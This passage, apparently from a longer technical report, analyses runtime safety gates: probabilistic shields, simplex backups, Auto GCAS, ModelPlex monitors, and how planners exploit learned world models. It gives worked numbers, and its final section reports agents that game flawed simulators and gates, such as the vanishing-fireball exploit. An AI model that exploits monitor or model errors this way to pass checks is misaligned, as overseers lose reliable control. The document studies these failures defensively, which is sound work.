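| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
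| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, the shield still raised the score, but looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player. In a second task, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse with other forklifts. Without a shield, it averaged −186 points and succeeded in 16% of episodes. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised these figures to −27.6 points and 31%, and shielding eight crossings raised them to 420 points and 71%.

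The scores come from training, so they show that shielded agents do better early on, but not whether unshielded agents would catch up with much longer training. The shield also uses a ten-step forecast of the ghosts' movements that the unshielded agent lacks, so some of the improvement comes from that forecast. Jansen and colleagues also loosened the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress. This avoids deadlock, but it lets an agent access riskier actions by getting stuck.

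### One junction and twenty junctions

Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction with three routes. The world model estimates the probability of a collision before the next junction at 0.001 for the long way round, 0.02 for a busy aisle and 0.30 for the loading bay. The learner prefers the loading bay because it is the fastest route and fast deliveries earn the most reward. The shield has a fixed limit of 0.05 per decision, so it blocks the loading bay and permits the other two routes. The relative rule with δ = 0.04 would do the same, since the busy aisle is 20 times as risky as the long way round and the loading bay is 300 times as risky.

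The learner instead chooses the busy aisle, here and at 19 more identical junctions. The probability of getting through all 20 without a collision is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the total risk is about 33%, even though each decision was well within the limit. If every action had been exactly at the limit, the total risk would have been 64%.

A stricter limit isn't a very good solution. Keeping the total risk over 20 junctions below 5% would require a limit of about 0.26% at each, which rules out the busy aisle everywhere. But a robot that used the aisle once and went the long way round 19 times would have a total risk of only 3.8%. Using the aisle twice would raise the total to 5.7%. Whether the aisle is acceptable at the twelfth junction therefore depends on what the robot did at the first eleven, which a shield that considers each decision separately doesn't record.

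Suppose a leaking pipe has wet the floor of the busy aisles. The robot takes longer to stop, which raises the real risk in each aisle to 0.15. The world model has no variable for the state of the floor, so the shield looks up the robot's position, finds 0.02 and approves the action. It does this at all 20 junctions, although the probability of at least one collision is about 96%. Even a collision wouldn't change the table. Lowering the limit wouldn't reliably help, because the water could just as easily be on the long way round.

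### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A strict shield never lets the specification fail and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that a shield cannot, in general, do both when the specification tolerates some risk.

Their proof can be retold with a robot that enters a left or a right aisle at random, with equal probability. Each aisle has a safe route and a bad route that always ends in a collision, and the total probability of a collision may not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the bad route in only one aisle is therefore acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. If the robot proposes the bad route in the left aisle, a shield that blocks it may be interfering with an acceptable policy. But a shield that permits the bad route in both aisles could allow a policy that always collides.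 The right decision depends on what the robot would have done in the other aisle, which the shield cannot observe. Access to the planner's policy would provide that information, even without the reasons behind the policy.

Heck and colleagues compared three kinds of shield on a simulated delivery drone flown by an agent that ignored safety, with a 20% limit on the probability of a crash. A shield that judged each decision separately permitted all of the agent's choices and left the risk at 24.0%. A strict shield eliminated the risk but permitted only 20.7% of the choices. A shield that took account of the run so far permitted 65.6%, with a total risk of 20.0%. In a power-management task with a 1% limit, the per-decision shield left the risk at 47.9%.

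Heck and colleagues build a shield with memory by starting with one that permits only the safest actions and adding permissions one at a time. Each permission covers one choice after one history. A program then recomputes the highest total risk that any permitted behaviour could reach, and rejects the new permission if this exceeds the limit. The order matters because permissions granted early can use up allowed risk that later, more useful ones would need. The method can take tens of thousands of steps of experience, and it assumes that the model's probabilities are correct.

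Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of the unseen aisle by making the agent commit in advance. Their shield keeps a budget, which is the probability of a violation still allowed in the rest of the run. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts the action only if the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, is no more than the current budget. Before entering an aisle, the robot with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, but it would then have to drive safely if it ended up on the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield permits every policy that is safe in the model and no others. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent now gives the shield information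 about its plans for situations that may never arise.

### When the model comes from data

The budget shield also works when the exact probabilities are unknown. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each probability from recorded data and have the shield use the worst values in those ranges. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar worst-case approach to agents that learn entirely from a fixed set of records.

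The drawback is a weaker guarantee and more blocked actions. Suppose the warehouse has records of 1,000 trips through the busy aisle, 20 of which ended in a collision. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the true risk within about 0.051 of the observed 0.02, with 99% confidence. The worst case within that range is 0.071, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks the aisle. With 10,000 trips and 200 collisions, the worst case falls to 0.036 and the shield permits it. Sharper bounds would need fewer trips, but the data must still come from real collisions or from a simulator realistic enough to replace them. There is still a small chance that the true risk lies outside the range.

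Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent and the shield learn together. They assume that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The shield starts cautious, and a program recomputes it after every 1,000 episodes as data accumulates. An agent that always obeyed such a shield might stay on the first route the shield approved and never gather the data needed to approve a better one. So on about one step in twenty, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. Guaranteeing safety during training was a large part of the original reason for having a shield, and these random actions give up that guarantee.

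The trained agents didn't always stay within the limit of a 5% chance of becoming unsafe over the next 100 steps. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes with the final policy were unsafe. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept it there because it rated less explored states as riskier. In another task, where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, the learned shield kept unsafe episodes to about 4%, but the average reward was 8.27, compared with 19.86 for a shield that had the true probabilities.

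A shield can also have no effect if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Brorholt and colleagues built a crossroads where the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding one carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

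Learning the probabilities would help only a little with the wet floor. If the records mix wet and dry days, the estimate is an average, which is too low whenever the floor is wet. If the leak starts after the shield is finished, the estimates describe only a dry floor, however precise they are. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment doesn't change.

Some variables in the model may be hidden from the robot. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) is part of a line of work on agents with this limitation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that such shields still require known values for the probabilities that matter for safety. Suppose a shield allows a collision risk of up to 0.05, and a forklift may be parked around a corner. Turning the corner has a risk of 0.30 if the forklift is there and 0.001 if it isn't. If the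 shield has to cover both possibilities, it blocks the turn until the robot can see whether the forklift is there. If the model instead gives the forklift a 10% chance of being there, the average risk is about 0.031, and the shield permits the turn. The robot then gets around the corner more often, but its safety depends on whether the 10% estimate is right.

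## Backup controllers and model monitors in aircraft and vehicles

A shield's table of permitted actions can become enormous for an aircraft or a car, so engineers often choose one simple backup controller and, before each action, check only whether it could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it could, the action goes ahead, even if it is a bad one.

### The simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out this idea in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Engineers call the design the simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation at the same university, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

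Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow, simple program sorts lists correctly, but can't verify a much faster one. They can let the fast program rearrange the list while a small verified component stops it from adding, changing or deleting items. The component then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. Sha notes that the final list is correct no matter what does the fast sorting, even if it is a person.

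Commands that control a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to, and allows the command if the backup controller could still stabilise the system from there.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a simpler one based on control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been used for more than 25 years. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the simpler one can handle. Sha also mentions a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

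Designers still have to prove that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the backup or the switch between them, and that the backup will run on time and work correctly when it takes over. The backup policy in ARIA's first plan would have needed the same assurances.

### Half a second of acceleration

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 60 metres away. The planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², so the gate adds up two distances:

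- accelerating: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres
- braking from 21 m/s: 21² ÷ (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres

The total is 54.35 metres, so the gate approves the proposal. Half a second later the obstacle is 49.75 metres away. Accelerating again would need 59.15 metres, and holding the speed for half a second would need 54.6 metres, so the gate rejects both. The backup controller then brakes, and the car stops 5.65 metres short of the obstacle.

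Accelerating towards an obstacle was pointless, but the gate only had to check that the backup could still handle the result. The check therefore takes little computation, and it also depends heavily on the backup.

If ice halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², stopping from 21 m/s takes 88.2 metres and the total rises to 98.45 metres. The gate still uses 5 m/s², so it approves the same proposal, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. Refusing the proposal would have reduced the crash speed to 10 m/s but wouldn't have prevented the crash, because the car was already doing 20 m/s when the planner made the proposal and needed 80 metres to stop on this ice.

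### The pilot as an uninspected controller

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a system of this kind that has flown on American fighter aircraft for more than a decade. It prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. The pilot is the planner, and the system does not inspect the pilot's reasoning. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) reported that the US Air Force would begin installing Auto GCAS on F-16s that autumn.

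The system's world model combines a digital map of the terrain with the aircraft's position, velocity and predicted path. The system continuously compares the predicted path with the terrain profile and starts a backup autopilot manoeuvre the instant they touch. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and then pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

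A minimum altitude would be a poor trigger because the height a recovery uses varies so much. As a rough estimate, an aircraft that pulls up in an arc at constant speed, with a net upward acceleration of 4 g, would lose about 4,000 feet levelling out from a 55-degree dive at 652 knots, but about 30 feet from a 10-degree dive at 300 knots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the designers therefore based the trigger on time to impact. Pilots in tests didn't want to get closer to the ground than about 1.5 seconds from impact, and the designers set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot flying low on purpose is therefore likely to pull up before the system does.

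Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One would expect a gate for a dangerous AI system to have almost the reverse order. The designers were willing to let the system fail to prevent some crashes rather than take control from pilots who didn't need help. A system that used a sound over-approximation of the aircraft's possible paths would have prevented more crashes, but it would also have intervened more often during low flying.

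The designers tuned this balance through extensive flight testing. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that a 2010 test project carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers later adjusted the predictions, the recovery manoeuvre and the altitude buffers to protect against more crashes and reduce unnecessary activations.

There can be little time to recover from a dive. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a student pilot in an F-16 whose instructor called for him to recover as he passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots. Two seconds later the aircraft was at 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive, and the instructor called again. The system took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, as the instructor was making a third call. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* describes two other cases, in which the pilots had lost consciousness under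 high g-forces. The system activated at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

*Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one in Alaska in June 2020 whose pilot had become disoriented. These counts are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they don't give a failure rate because they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent.

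The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from controlled flight into terrain, which make up 75% of F-16 fatalities. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. A specification against flying a working aircraft into the ground doesn't cover the accidents that cause most of the remaining deaths.

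The testers also found a serious problem with handing over control. Pilots wanted the final say, so the first test aircraft let them override the autopilot at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, one of the system's developers, as saying that even the slightest override in the wrong direction would send the aircraft below the minimum altitude. The recovery could fail even when the terrain model and the prediction were right, because the aircraft was no longer flying the manoeuvre that the computer had checked. Further tests and discussions with F-22 pilots convinced the team that pilots should not be able to override the autopilot at all times.

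The world model can also be wrong. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* says the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. If the position is wrong or the database leaves out an obstacle, the computer compares the aircraft's path with terrain that doesn't match what is actually there.

Engineers are still looking for better ways to protect aircraft without restricting pilots unnecessarily. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses mathematical conditions that limit how quickly an aircraft may approach the edge of the safe region. In simulations, the design prevented 99.88% of collisions, missing about one in 830, and never activated unnecessarily.

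### When the backup is a black box too

Auto GCAS has a backup that engineers understand well. For many other systems, finding a backup that they can prove safe is itself a hard problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for this proof by checking the backup's plan instead of the backup. At each step, their system works as follows:

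1. The planner proposes one command.
2. The backup adds further commands that are supposed to lead to safety.
3. The gate predicts what would happen if the system carried out the whole sequence and then repeated its last command forever.
4. If every predicted state is acceptable, the gate stores the sequence and carries out the planner's command. If not, it carries out the next command from the sequence that it stored earlier.

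A command is recoverable if, whatever disturbances the model allows, some sequence of commands could keep the system safe forever afterwards. The backup's sequence serves as a certificate, so the gate only has to check it. The induction used for the automated car's fail-safe trajectory also shows that a system that starts with a safe sequence always has one, even if both controllers are faulty. If the check takes too long, the gate abandons it and continues with the stored sequence.

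A gate that rejected every proposal would be just as safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the planner keeps full control when all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists for the proposed command, and the gate accepts every safe plan. A poor backup therefore reduces performance but not safety.

The researchers first tested the design on simulated robots that started in a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers used an optimisation program, which the researchers could make unreliable by limiting how long it searched. In a test with 12 robots, the gate rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot version with added sensor errors or disturbances, predicting the possible positions took about two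 milliseconds on a laptop.

The second test used simulated F-16s. The planner sent each aircraft straight across a circle, so they would all meet in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks trained to imitate the collision-avoidance rules for unmanned aircraft, which originally filled hundreds of gigabytes. The rules had mostly been analysed for encounters between two aircraft, so using them for larger groups was a good way to provoke errors.

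| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |

The gate required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. Without it, the networks allowed a near collision among three aircraft, and they kept four aircraft safe but sent them on much longer detours than necessary. With the gate, fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

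This is encouraging evidence that a gate can control neural networks that make mistakes, but it comes only from simulation. The gate predicted the aircraft's movements with the same model that the simulation used to move them, so the world model was exact. A margin of half a foot would mean very little in real wind. The prediction also ran at only 55 times real speed per aircraft. One laptop simulating all 15 in turn would get through about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft needed nearly a minute to reach the middle of the circle. A real system would need faster prediction, or it would often have to fall back on stored plans.

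### ModelPlex: monitors derived from a proof

Simplex checks whether a command is acceptable in the model but doesn't by itself check whether the model still fits the world. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that checks both, using runtime monitors derived from a model that engineers have already proved safe.

The model is a short program that combines the controller's choices with the equations of motion. In the car's case, the program chooses between accelerating and braking, and it may accelerate only if enough room remains. The position and speed then change according to the equations for up to half a second, and the program repeats. With a theorem prover, engineers establish a statement of the form

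start → [program] safe,

which means that if the car starts in an acceptable state, every possible run of the program keeps it safe. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that each repetition preserves. Here the invariant is that the car can always stop in the space it has: *v*² ÷ (2*B*) ≤ *d*, where *v* is its speed, *B* its braking and *d* the distance to the obstacle.

The actual controller may be a neural network that looks nothing like the one in the model. ModelPlex therefore produces a controller monitor, which checks each command against the choices that the proven model permits. If the car can accelerate at *A* for a time *T*, the monitor permits acceleration only when

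*vT* + ½*AT*² + (*v* + *AT*)² ÷ (2*B*) ≤ *d*.

With the numbers from the example, the left side is 54.35 metres. The gate's rule follows from the proof, so engineers don't have to write it by hand and risk a mismatch.

The method also produces a model monitor, which checks whether the change between two successive measurements fits the model. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second should then be travelling at 21 m/s. If the measurements don't fit, the safety proof no longer applies, and the system switches to a fail-safe action.

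A monitor that checks only the specification is simpler but sounds the alarm too late, for example when two cars touch. Mitsch and Platzer point out that even the model monitor may detect a deviation only after the system has become unsafe. They therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks whether the system would still satisfy the invariant at the end of the next cycle if its motion differed from the model by up to a stated amount. They say no guarantee is possible without some limit on the deviation.

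Mitsch and Platzer automatically derived controller monitors for models of a water tank, a cruise control, a speed limiter and a ground robot. The fastest version of their software took 0.3 to 23.4 seconds for each. The monitors contained 12 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations, few enough to evaluate very quickly in a moving vehicle. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied the approach to the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, a set of rules for self-driving cars. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), these monitors improve on ordinary simplex monitors because engineers can prove them correct and because they check the whole model as well as the controller's decisions.

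### Would a monitor detect the ice in time?

In the braking example, the controller monitor approves the burst of acceleration because its formula contains the wrong value for the brakes. The model monitor then compares the car's movement with the prediction and finds no difference, because accelerating at 2 m/s² takes less grip than the ice provides. The car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, as it would on a dry road.

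The problem first becomes detectable when the car brakes. After a tenth of a second, its speed should have fallen to 20.5 m/s but is still 20.75 m/s. A model monitor with good enough sensors would detect this difference almost at once, but by then the obstacle is less than 50 metres away and the car needs about 88 metres to stop. The alarm triggers the fail-safe action, which adds nothing because that action is braking and the car is already doing it.

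*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to systems with imperfect sensors, explains that monitors detect violations of the model through their physical effects. In the model, the system could still recover if the fallback took over when the violation began. In the ice example, the violation has no physical effect until the fallback takes over, and the fallback no longer works.

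The prediction monitor would help only if its assumptions already covered the problem. Allowing for some deviation over the next half second isn't enough if the invariant still assumes normal braking after that. Engineers would have to write the invariant to assume braking of 2.5 m/s². The gate would then require 98.45 metres for the burst of acceleration, even on a dry day, unless it could detect that conditions were dry.

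A thermometer or a sensor for wheel slip could provide this information. The car could also test its brakes from time to time, but braking below 2.5 m/s² would reveal nothing because it would match the model. The car would have to brake harder than that while the obstacle was still more than 80 metres away, and the ice would have to begin before that point. Monitoring works best against errors that show up in ordinary operation, and an error that affects only the backup can stay hidden until the emergency unless engineers deliberately look for it.

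### Learning agents with monitors

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), used these monitors to restrict a reinforcement-learning agent. As long as the model monitor detects no mismatch between the last step and the model, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. They prove that if the model is accurate, any learning algorithm restricted this way stays safe during and after training, as with a strict shield.

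They tried the method on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After training, they ran each agent's policy from 12,848 starting positions, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. In a second version of the test, the simulator shifted the car's position slightly with a probability of 5%, which the model didn't allow for. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

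| Simulation | Agent | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random shifts | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random shifts | Without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all the crashes, but the agent still did its job badly, losing the car ahead from 96% of the starting positions. The specification forbade only collisions, and falling behind is an easy way to avoid them. The agent without monitors was also a very weak learner, which makes the comparison less impressive. It crashed from 10,644 positions after 1,000 training steps, and a hundred times as much training barely improved it.

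The response to a model monitor failure is the more contentious part of the design. Mitsch and Platzer switch to the fail-safe action, but Fulton and Platzer let the agent try any action, including those that are unsafe according to the model. They reason that the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe, so there is no good reason to insist on the verified ones. On the ice, an agent with this freedom might discover that it can steer around the obstacle, but it might also accelerate. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield gives the agent the same freedom outside its model.

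Fulton and Platzer also tested rewarding the agent for returning to conditions the model describes. When shifts had a 50% probability, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34. At 5%, the counts were three and two, a difference too small to mean much. Once the agent is outside the conditions the model describes, its safety depends on what it has learned, so the gate no longer justifies leaving that uninspected.

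## Planners that exploit errors in a learned world model

The random shifts in Fulton and Platzer's simulator took the car outside its model by accident. A planner's search can also lead it to places where the model is wrong. The risk is greatest when the world model is a neural network trained on recordings, because such a network can be accurate in situations like those in the recordings and badly wrong elsewhere. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner finds a plan that does well in the model only because of the model's errors.

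### Fireballs that vanish

The best-known early case dates from 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a learned simulation of a scene from the shooting game *Doom*. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average of 750. The work went as follows:

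1. A program that moved at random played 10,000 games and recorded them.
2. One network learned to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current frame, the action and its own memory. This network was the world model.
4. A very simple controller, with 1,088 adjustable weights, played inside the world model's predictions. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the weights that survived longest.
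5. The researchers then ran the controller in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that, in some games, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could make it disappear by moving. Neither is possible in the real game. The world model had learned only which events tend to follow others in recordings of random play, and the controller's movements took the model into states unlike those in the recordings.

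Ha and Schmidhuber also point out that the controller could read the world model's memory, which is like letting a player see the internal state of the game engine. This access made the model's errors easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and says the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

The world model produces probabilities for several possible next frames, and the simulation draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the simulation nearly always draws the most likely frame, and above 1 it draws unlikely ones more often than the model predicts. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

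| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820. Anyone who chose a controller by its simulated score would have picked the first one, which scored slightly lower than random play in the real game.

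Some of these failures are ordinary gaps in the model rather than exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, because the simulation never samples the less likely continuation in which a fireball forms. A controller trained there has no reason to learn to dodge. The disappearing fireballs are exploitation, because the model does simulate the danger and the controller finds a way to remove it.

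Randomness helps against the second failure because an exploit needs the simulation to go wrong in a particular way, often several times in a row. Suppose a trick needs ten consecutive wrong responses. If each occurs 99% of the time, the trick works in 90% of games. If added noise lowers the chance of each response to 80%, the trick works in only 11%, and dodging becomes the better policy. The noise also makes the simulation less realistic, and at a setting of 1.30 the simulation was so difficult that the controller learned less. The researchers could tell that 1.15 was the best setting only by playing the real game, and this test can't be used for a plan that people can't safely try out.

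### The arithmetic of selection

A gate can be very accurate on average and still fail against a planner that searches. Suppose a planner produces 10,000 candidate plans, of which 6,000 are unsafe. The gate passes all 4,000 safe plans and wrongly passes 0.1% of the unsafe ones, which is six plans. A plan picked at random from the 4,006 approved would be unsafe about 0.15% of the time. But if the planner scores those six plans highest, it will pick an unsafe plan every time.

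This can happen without any intent to deceive, as with the car's worn tyres. Unsafe plans often score well because they skip precautions that take time or money. If the planner takes its scores from the same world model as the gate, a single error can both hide a plan's danger and raise its score, as happened with the vanishing fireballs.

Planners rarely evaluate every possible plan, so the risk depends on how many they evaluate. In the next table, we assume that the planner compares a random selection of the approved plans and that the six unsafe ones score highest.

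| Approved plans compared | Chance of choosing an unsafe plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| All 4,006 | 100% |

Improving the gate helps, but more search can cancel the improvement. If the gate wrongly passed only 0.01% of unsafe plans, there would still be a 45% chance that at least one of the 6,000 got through. If the planner then produced a million candidates with the same share unsafe, about 60 unsafe plans would get through.

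Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value leads to overestimation even when unsafe plans have no particular advantage. Suppose ten plans are each worth 100 points, and the model's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 115 on average. With 1,000 such plans it will be about 132, although the chosen plan is still worth only 100. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It occurs even though the estimate for any plan named in advance is right on average.

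Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to safety specifications. A measurable stand-in for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so when a system optimises for it. For example, the number of reported injuries is a reasonable measure of factory safety until someone rewards managers for lowering it, because they can also lower it by discouraging reports. The optimizer's curse needs only random error, while Goodhart's law also covers systematic differences like this one. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it applies to is good at planning.

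### What a proof is worth if the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how model error weakens a proof. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, the specification should hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 37%. Over 100 steps it would be 90%. Reaching 99% over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 0.00001. These percentages are lower limits, since many errors do no harm, but they show how quickly a small error weakens a guarantee.

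The formula is easy to misuse because developers usually measure error as an average over recorded data. Suppose engineers test a warehouse robot's world model on a million recorded steps and find it wrong on 1,000, all of them steps in which the robot pushes a box against a wall and the model predicts that the box will pass through. The average error is 0.001, so the formula seems to give 98% reliability for a 20-step plan. The model is actually 100% reliable for a plan that stays away from walls, but it is wrong at every step of a plan that keeps pushing a box against a wall, and the formula then gives no guarantee. The planner is likely to choose the plan that pushes against the wall, because in the model a route through the wall is a short cut.

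So ε has to limit the error at every step of the plan that the planner chooses. Nobody knows that plan in advance, so in practice the limit has to hold for every plan that the gate might approve. Testing the model on more recordings of the same kind can't establish this. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that a model usually learns to match observed futures, but a planner needs it to compare the consequences of many actions that nobody took. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, add that the search keeps returning to action sequences where the error is favourable, even if such errors are rare in the data.

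A theoretical result suggests that better training won't remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) counts a model as exploitable if it strictly prefers one policy to another when the opposite is true in reality. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in reality, and *J*′(π) the reward that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

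*J*(π) > *J*(π′) but *J*′(π′) > *J*′(π).

The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the planner can vary its policy continuously, for example by changing the probability of each action, unless the model's ranking of the policies exactly matches their true ranking. (The proof also excludes the trivial cases where all policies are equally good in reality or according to the model.) Restricting the planner to near-optimal policies doesn't help.

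The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount and a planner may never come across it. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the distance between the real and predicted probabilities of what happens next. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal can exceed *t* on both sides as long as the planning horizon is shorter than

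√(*t* / δ).

With δ = 0.001 and *t* = 1, the horizon is about 31 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only tenfold, to about 316 steps. This limit also depends on the worst error, not the average. The theorem applies to models that give a single set of probabilities, so it doesn't rule out a gate that uses a sound over-approximation.

### Exploitation in current models

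Learned world models have improved much since 2018, but planners still exploit their errors. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested three published models that turn camera images into lists of numbers and predict how actions will change those numbers. Their main planner used the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure. The planner draws 300 action sequences at random, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes come closest to the goal, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats for 30 rounds.

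Tian and colleagues tested a planner on 148 versions of a task in which an agent has to get through a door into another room. After each round of the planner's search, they ran its current plan in a simulator. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Throughout the search, the world model predicted that the plans were getting better. By round 30, the planner had replaced a working plan with a failing one on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

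Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. So exploitation is common but far from universal, even among similar systems.

The researchers also took pairs of candidate plans at different stages of the search and measured how much of the predicted difference between them was real. On the door task, it was 85% at round 10 but only 44% at round 20. One would expect this drop from the optimizer's curse, because once the search has discarded the obviously bad plans, errors in the model account for more of the predicted difference between those that remain.

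A gate could not reliably detect these plans here by checking whether they looked unusual. Tian and colleagues tried several measures, scoring each on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost of a plan scored 0.51 on the door task and 0.55 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. None of the other measures based on the model's predictions scored above 0.63. The model usually predicted that a failing plan would end in an ordinary state close to the training data, and that prediction was false.

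On the door task, the fault was in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and still passed its usual validation test. It therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82% and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. Understanding the planner would not have revealed the fault, because the cross-entropy method is a few lines of well-understood mathematics and was working as intended.

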